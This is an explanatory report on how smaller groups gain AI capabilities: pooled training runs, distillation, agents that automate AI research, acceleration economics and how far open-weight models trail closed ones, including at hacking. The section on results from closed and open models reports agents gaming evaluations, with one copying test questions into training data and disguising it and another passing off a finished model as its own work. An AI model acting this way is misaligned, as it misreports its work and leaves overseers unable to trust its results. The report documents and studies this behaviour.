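Both runs had some centralized parts. *Covenant-72B* relied on a validator and one company's storage service. *Agora* admitted machines through a single gatekeeper program, and its developer, Pluralis Research, hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. Someone could interrupt either run at those points. Stopping such a project permanently would be harder, because *Agora*'s code is public and another group could start again.

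### How good the pooled models are

Lidin and colleagues compared their model with earlier internet-trained models and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The FLOP figures below come from the formula above. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Who could take part | MMLU score |
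|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone | – |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only | 65.6 |

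Covenant-72B is a real advance on the other pooled models, and it matches Llama 2 on this test with little more than half the computing power. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its successors surpassed it long ago. Covenant-72B used about a fifth of Marin's computing power and a twenty-fifth of the worked example's. The run showed that strangers can train a large model together, though the result was well below the frontier.

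Post-training may suit pooled computers better. In reinforcement learning, most machines only have to generate attempts at a task, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was trained on a central cluster instead.

### How far pooling can scale

Epoch AI expects that bandwidth will not be the main limit for some time. INTELLECT-1 used only simple forms of the methods above. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a run 64 times as large, and that sending data while the chips keep computing would multiply that by four. Together these would bring a run set up like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the worked example. Nobody has tested all the methods together at that size.

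Quality also falls as more participants train separately. In experiments with an earlier method, going from one participant to eight lowered quality as much as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that pattern held, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing power as a central cluster to reach the same result. *SPICE* (2026) limits the loss of quality by having each participant send fewer numbers to more of the others.

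The harder problem is attracting enough chips. Using two existing networks as guides, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times. At its peak, Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers for protein research, could have completed a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt data centre for AI.

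The computing power used in pooled runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract frontier amounts of computing power this decade. The 2026 runs in the table are consistent with that doubt, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing power as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used much less than either. Pooled models can matter even if they don't reach the frontier, because, as Epoch AI notes, they limit what governments can regulate through large data centres.

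### Distillation

Followers can also save computing power by distilling a leader's stronger model. They send it a large number of prompts, discard the bad answers and train their own model on the rest. The answers may include reasoning steps, tool calls and whole agent sessions as well as final results. The leader has already worked out how to produce good answers, so followers can skip much of that search.

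A model trained "from scratch" may still get part of its ability indirectly from earlier models, through synthetic training data. About a fifth of the text in the short final phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining was synthetic web text, which other models typically generate.

People who follow the field agree that distillation helps but disagree about how much. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wants governments to act against distillation, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

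Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models who works on OLMo, also concedes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation probably explains a large part of the catching up. But Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns mostly from its own attempts instead of a teacher's answers. A follower that copies a leader's answers doesn't get the environments and graders that produced them.

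Lambert also points to causes other than copying. Chinese labs build openly on one another's innovations. Each improvement in performance takes a much larger increase in computing power, so the leaders' larger budgets may buy them only a modest advantage. Developers can also train towards public benchmarks, which makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Neither Amodei nor Lambert quantifies how much distillation contributes, and the dispute will probably continue until someone trains comparable models with and without a leading model's outputs.

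Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on a stronger model and on access to that model's answers, which the provider can restrict. If the leaders stopped improving, distillation alone would bring followers close to the leaders' level, but they would need their own reinforcement learning and research to go further.

### Cheaper methods

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power, and Marin's records show this happening with public methods. Hall reports that switching from a standard design to a mixture of experts made training 6.7 times as efficient in theory, but only 3.6 times in practice because the hardware could not deliver the whole gain. Snowball's base model used a tenth of the FLOP of Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model and outscored it on the earlier model's own set of benchmarks. Better data and a longer training run probably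 account for part of this improvement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better algorithms.

Cheaper training methods lower the price of any fixed level of capability. The training run in the worked example will cost less each year and produce a better model. These methods do not necessarily close the gap to the frontier, because a leading developer that learns them can apply them to far more chips.

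Followers also depend on published methods. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model combines an optimiser, a normalisation method and several other components from earlier research. If the leading labs keep their best methods secret, outsiders must rediscover them through experiments, which also take computing power. This dependence is weaker than in distillation, because anyone who understands a published method can use it, and followers can learn from each other, as the Chinese labs do.

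### If a new method needed very little computing power

All these costs apply to future AI only if it resembles today's large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes instead expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) to come from a different kind of algorithm, one closer to the brain's.

Byrnes regards the human cortex as a largely uniform learning algorithm. Its instructions fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, though nobody yet knows how it works. Byrnes guesses, based on an estimate of the computation a brain performs, that someone could train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could then do it. Byrnes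 also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research.

Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* object more to the suddenness it predicts than to the idea of a new algorithm. One argues that early versions would be inefficient and would first become useful on huge clusters. Someone with a much larger cluster would therefore have a system able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter cites Go, where progress from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player probably took 30 to 300 times more computing power. Another commenter points out that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own.

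Byrnes replies that the parts may achieve nothing new until nearly all of them are in place. In support, a third commenter says that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone copying a finished one piece by piece might see nothing work until the last piece goes in.

The scenario also depends on language models falling short, which Byrnes admits could be wrong. Byrnes expects them never to pass the test of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. But Byrnes thinks they will probably help researchers find the missing algorithm, much as earlier research tools have.

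If Byrnes is right, delaying the release of large models' weights would do little to stop others from building dangerous AI, because they would not need those weights. Researchers would instead have to withhold the method, which could fit in a paper and a small code repository. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate researchers who publish experiments with toy models that discussing such regulation is a waste of time. Knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly. If the first commenter is right instead, the new method would be confined to large clusters for a year or more, and during that time the clusters' owners would still affect who could use it by deciding whether to release weights.

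## AI agents that build or improve AI from public parts

AI agents can now do a good share of the trial runs and debugging that kept Marin's staff busy, and each improved model could help build the next. The strongest results so far come from agents that run on closed models. Open-weight models can do the same kind of work, though less well.

### The research loop

An agent starts with a model to improve and a way of scoring it. It changes the training code or data, runs the training, scores the result, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to climbing a hill in fog, because no formula gives the best training recipe and the agent has to try one, wait hours for a noisy score, and then decide what to try next. The agent does better than blind trial and error because it can draw on the research literature and investigate why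 a change helped.

In one cycle of their experiment, an agent noticed that its fine-tuned model got stuck repeating itself whenever it had to pick the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning did not fix this, because the training answers were generated with some randomness and rarely got stuck. The agent therefore had the model generate a quarter of those answers by always picking the most likely token. With this change and a new set of training problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Another agent adopted the idea and reached 61.7.

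Most parts of the loop are public. Zhou and colleagues' agents worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base with public datasets and two open-source packages, one for training models and one for merging them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes with the code for a system whose agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Mercor, a company that sells expert training data, published the full script it used to retrain a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model alongside *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). Good training environments are scarcer, as Marin found, and the agent itself is often not public.

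### Results from closed models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve a small base model on one benchmark, given internet access and ten hours on a single H100 but no starter code or training data. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the original base models and 51.1 per cent for their developers' finished versions. Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a function-calling test, compared with 67 per cent for Google's finished version, although Google had been building a general assistant and the agent only had to pass one test.

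After that test appeared in March 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in *ImportAI 449* that within two years models would find an open-weight model and improve it for a given purpose on their own. By October, Zhou and colleagues had shown much of this. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, worked as a team for 104 hours to improve one model at six kinds of task. People chose the base model and the goal but gave no research advice. The team raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3, while Alibaba's own instruction-following version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, the team's model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9. The work cost about $12,000, of which the agents' tokens made up only 9 per cent.

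Although the averages were equal, the agents' model did better than Alibaba's on multi-step tasks in a simulated household and worse on mathematics and logic. Alibaba's reasoning version of the same model scored well above both, with 80.5 on the first set of tests and 63.0 on the second. The agents could not call stronger models but benefited from them indirectly. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples, which its publishers had distilled from other models. It supplied 76 to 87 per cent of the public data in each agent's first training mix. Everything the team did afterwards recombined known methods with small fixes, and the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct.

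Agents can also reduce faults in a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a hidden benchmark and on larger models.

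Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure comes from the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The loop would presumably work for any behaviour that a benchmark can score, including behaviour that a model's developer had tried to prevent.

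Agents trying to raise a score sometimes cheat. In Rank and colleagues' test, Opus 4.6 performed best but was also flagged for cheating most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it copied test questions into its training data and changed the function names to hide the copying. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a related problem at the research group Arcadia Impact, where each automated run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often misunderstood what had happened. A small group without experts is more likely to believe a false improvement, and may then spend weeks building on it.

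### Results from open-weight models

Open-weight agents did much worse in Rank and colleagues' test. GLM 5 scored 13.9 per cent, Kimi K2.5 10.3 and MiniMax M2.5 9.5. Two older models, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, achieved no improvement. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained base models' score to 18.1 per cent, which was higher than any of these agents achieved by training them.

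Some of the gap may be due to the harness. The open-weight models all ran under OpenCode, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored only 7.7 per cent, compared with 19.7 under OpenAI's own harness. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 per cent with or without OpenCode, so a strong enough model could do well under it. Open-weight agents cheated too. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work.

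They have since improved quickly. By June, LLM Stats listed the open-weight MiniMax M3 at 37.1 per cent on this benchmark, well above every closed agent in the March results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the two groups. It measured one part of research skill, which is designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran it on one H100. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing training data, had a budget of 40 hours of chip time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

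The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much chip time as the experts to reach the same score. The last column of the table shows final results regardless of speed, on a scale where 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the experts' best.

| Model choosing the experiments | Weights | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 2.30 | 1.14 |
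| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.09 | 0.23 |

GLM 5.3 needed about 1.7 times as much chip time as the best experts, and K3 about 2.2 times. K3 was five times as efficient as K2.5. The estimates for single models are uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for GLM 5.3's multiplier runs from 0.33 to 1.49), and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the overall trend more. The multiplier for leading models, all of them closed, has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

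The main weakness of this evidence about self-built AI is that the coding agent always ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. The experiments therefore show that GLM 5.3 and K3 can direct research, but not that they can write and debug the code for it. A second weakness is that the tasks had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

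The models invented no new techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 final submissions checked against the literature and found only known techniques, combinations of them, and modified versions of them. The human experts' submissions fell into the same three groups, so this result does not distinguish the models from people who worked on the same problems with the same number of chip-hours.

Opus 5.5's multiplier is 3.9 times that of GLM 5.3. If that ratio held in Zhou and colleagues' campaign, using the open-weight GLM 5.3 as the agent would raise the GPU bill from $10,800 to roughly $42,000. The true figure could be a good deal higher, since GLM 5.3 would also have to do the coding, but a small company could afford several times $42,000.

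### The condition for acceleration

If AI does the research and the research improves AI, progress could speed up without any new hardware. Whether it does depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this in a number, *r*. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when that requirement halves. If researchers double the total effort they have ever put in, efficiency doubles *r* times:

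efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^*r*

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research done per day. Each doubling of cumulative research input takes twice as much work as the last, but the chips now do research 2^*r* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before.

On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress slows. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before.

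In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. Each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the previous one if *r* were 1.2, and 54 per cent as long if it were 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would then rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed constant and nothing else held research back. They add that the data are limited and the models highly simplified. A constant *r* above 1 would also imply infinite progress in a finite time, so *r* must eventually fall, though nobody knows when.

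AI does not yet do all the research, even in the leading laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. For that to happen, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that it is growing.

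That estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments, the skill that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. When they added it, the condition held for most plausible values, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money went to people, the condition held only under the more favourable assumptions, and it did not hold once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

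Tasks that only people can do can also hold up the rest of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology: the same chips can supply more AI research, and AI can take over tasks that used to need a person. In its model, research tasks depend on one another, so a thousand more AI researchers achieve little while they wait for a human decision. Parallel researchers also duplicate each other's work. Zhou and colleagues saw a small case of this when four copies of one AI model settled on the same recipe.

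### Why experiments may limit the speed

The calculation with *r* counts thinking as the only input to research, but agents also need chips to test their ideas. A fixed stock of chips won't necessarily stop the acceleration if better thinking can replace experiments. But if each new generation of models requires larger experiments, extra agents will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether research labour can replace computing power and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, the two replace each other easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly replace each other, so more labour without more chips brings little progress. The result depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models, which Chan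 and colleagues regard as unsettled. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, as Marin did when planning its data mix, but short trial runs can easily miss rare faults like Marin's numerical error.

Zhou and colleagues' records show that their agents spent 87 per cent of the time waiting for jobs to finish, while GPUs were idle for lack of work from an agent during less than 1 per cent of GPU hours. Extra agents would have had no free GPUs for their experiments. Returns on spending also shrank fast. The model's score reached about 50 after $1,100 had been spent and 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

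Better judgement saves chip time, as Opus 5.5 showed by matching the experts with less than half as much. Thinking for longer is less certain to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 generate far more text between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53 per cent, but the uncertainty interval included no efficiency gain. Thinking also cannot shorten a three-month training run, though agents may be able to avoid some long runs by repeatedly improving an existing model.

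### A small group and a large laboratory

A small group with tens of thousands of dollars could probably use open-weight agents to turn a small base model into a competent assistant, or to make a larger one better at a particular job. If the group used closed agents instead and the provider suspended its account, it could switch to GLM 5.3 or K3, though the work would be slower and contain more mistakes.

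Improving the agents themselves is much harder. The agents in these experiments never produced a model better than the one they ran on. Zhou and colleagues' agents improved a model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest model that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on had 72 billion. To make a better K3, a group would have to experiment on models of K3's size. A group with a cluster like Hyperstack's could run a few dozen K3 agents but would have no chips left for the agents' experiments. By contrast, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

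Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 times as many chips as a small group, and both start from the same models and methods. If research speed is proportional to hardware, a doubling of research input that takes the laboratory one month takes the group 83 years. Duplicated effort reduces the laboratory's advantage. If 1,000 times the effort made progress only 32 times as fast, the group would need a little under three years. In the formula above, a value of *r* greater than 1 does not help the group catch up, because the laboratory reaches the later, faster doublings first.

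Large laboratories already use AI to build and improve AI. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

The group's one shortcut is to download the next model that a large developer releases. A new release gives it both a better starting model and better agents, and the jump from K2.5 to K3 was far bigger than any improvement the group could have made with a few dozen chips. For now, small groups that use agents to build AI depend heavily on other people's releases. That would change if agents found a method that needed very little computing power, as Byrnes expects someone eventually will, or if small experiments turned out to be enough to improve large models.

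## How many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The release lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, and it affects how soon a small group can gain a new capability from other people's releases. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months. The shortest come from public benchmarks covering many skills, and the longest from private tests that developers cannot practise on. For hacking, most estimates fall between four and seven months.

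### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3, on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

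The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. K3.1 Pro still led the open models on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. An average over all days is therefore longer than an average over release days only.

The gap can also be measured in points on a given day. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Converting points into months requires knowing how fast closed models are improving. In May 2026, for example, the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index averaged 8 points. Epoch AI had found the top score rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a top score of 174 in November, about 15 points above the best model of April. At that faster pace, 8 points take less than four months. The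 comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in.

Lags also measure only how long open models took to catch up in the past. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it matched a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. That lag doesn't measure how long open developers would need to match the best closed model of January 2025. Anyone forecasting from past lags has to assume the next one will be similar.

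### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap in score of 7 points. It repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

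The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for counting an open model as level with a closed one. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model met the rule if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When the researchers instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

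The Artificial Analysis indexes give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months for the 23 open-weight models that had each set a new open record. The newest of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, with 51 points against 60 for the best closed model that day. Raschka used a version of the index made for comparisons over time and put the original K3 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

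The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models*, written in spring 2026 by the team behind WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The team collected results from 17 benchmarks and divided each into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, they measured the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

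These sources also disagree about the trend. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. Those dates are only a month apart, which shows how much a single release can change the result. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, too small a change to settle whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

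### Estimates for hacking

The most detailed comparison for one dangerous skill, hacking, is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

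The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into and take over without help. The attack in a range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

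AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of a range run with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
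| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could buy about 70 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated runs help only if some get past the step where the model usually stalls. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.

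Other testers reached similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which implies a lag of four months. A study summarised in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* found that the earlier GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months. The study rated models by how long human experts need for the tasks that the models can complete half the time.

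*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, trails the best closed models by six to seven months. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes it as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The lag would be about five months if counted from the model's release, which is in the middle of AISI's range.

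### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the index that Raschka used. The team's 2025 post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML alone, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do it. The post also found that no open model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months, although R1 had matched it on other tests after four months.

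An open model can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2. On Raschka's general index, K3 was only about three months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause.

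Developers can deliberately widen or narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Axios reported that Chinese labs were fine-tuning open-weight models to be better at hacking (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

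Training towards public benchmarks probably explains much of the difference between public and private tests. Epoch AI gives it as a reason why its estimate of the lag may be too low. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers get more feedback from business customers, though it calls this speculation. But private tests can make open models look worse than they are. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where unnoticed faults in the setup can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the "private" benchmarks.

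Open-weight models lag further on long tasks. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long plan. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few ranges.

The largest unknown is what closed developers have not released. Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to customers. In August 2026 Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally and take months to release them. Chinese developers use those months to improve their own models. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, an open model that matches it in August has a measured lag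 of four months, though the capability has existed for seven. The measured lag is the right one for customers who want to know what they give up by choosing an open model, but it understates how long the capability existed before anyone could download it.

### When an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview was due

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The table adds each lag to April 2026.

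| Estimate | Lag in months | Open-weight equivalent due |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 2–3 | June–July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | 3 | July 2026 |
| yaroslavvb, general ability | 3.4 | July–August 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 (6 with the stricter rule) | August (October) 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4–6 | August–October 2026 |
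| AISI, hacking | 4–7 | August–November 2026 |
| Barry, hacking | 6–7 | October–November 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8–10 | December 2026–February 2027 |

Raschka and Barry published after some of these dates, so their rows are checks made in hindsight. There was also good reason to doubt the whole calculation, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat it. Andrew Strait of AISI was less cautious in June. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that he put open models perhaps five to seven months behind and warned that they could soon have similar abilities.

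K3 did not qualify in July. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved this in 41 tries, while the most capable models averaged 20 successes. K3 also did much worse than those models on the range "The Last Ones". *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had already finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts.

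GLM-5.3 is the first plausible open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Axios reports that in Z.ai's own tests it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". If they are right, the lag was between four and five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues that its own models are better protected, so it has some interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But calling a rival's model as capable as Mythos Preview also weakens Anthropic's claim to a technical lead.

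In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the government tester AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defences. One of them, "Doing Life", simulates a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one success in ten attempts means little, and neither model finished the hardest range. Each successful run cost about $42 by AISI's figures, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had tried to reduce its hacking ability.

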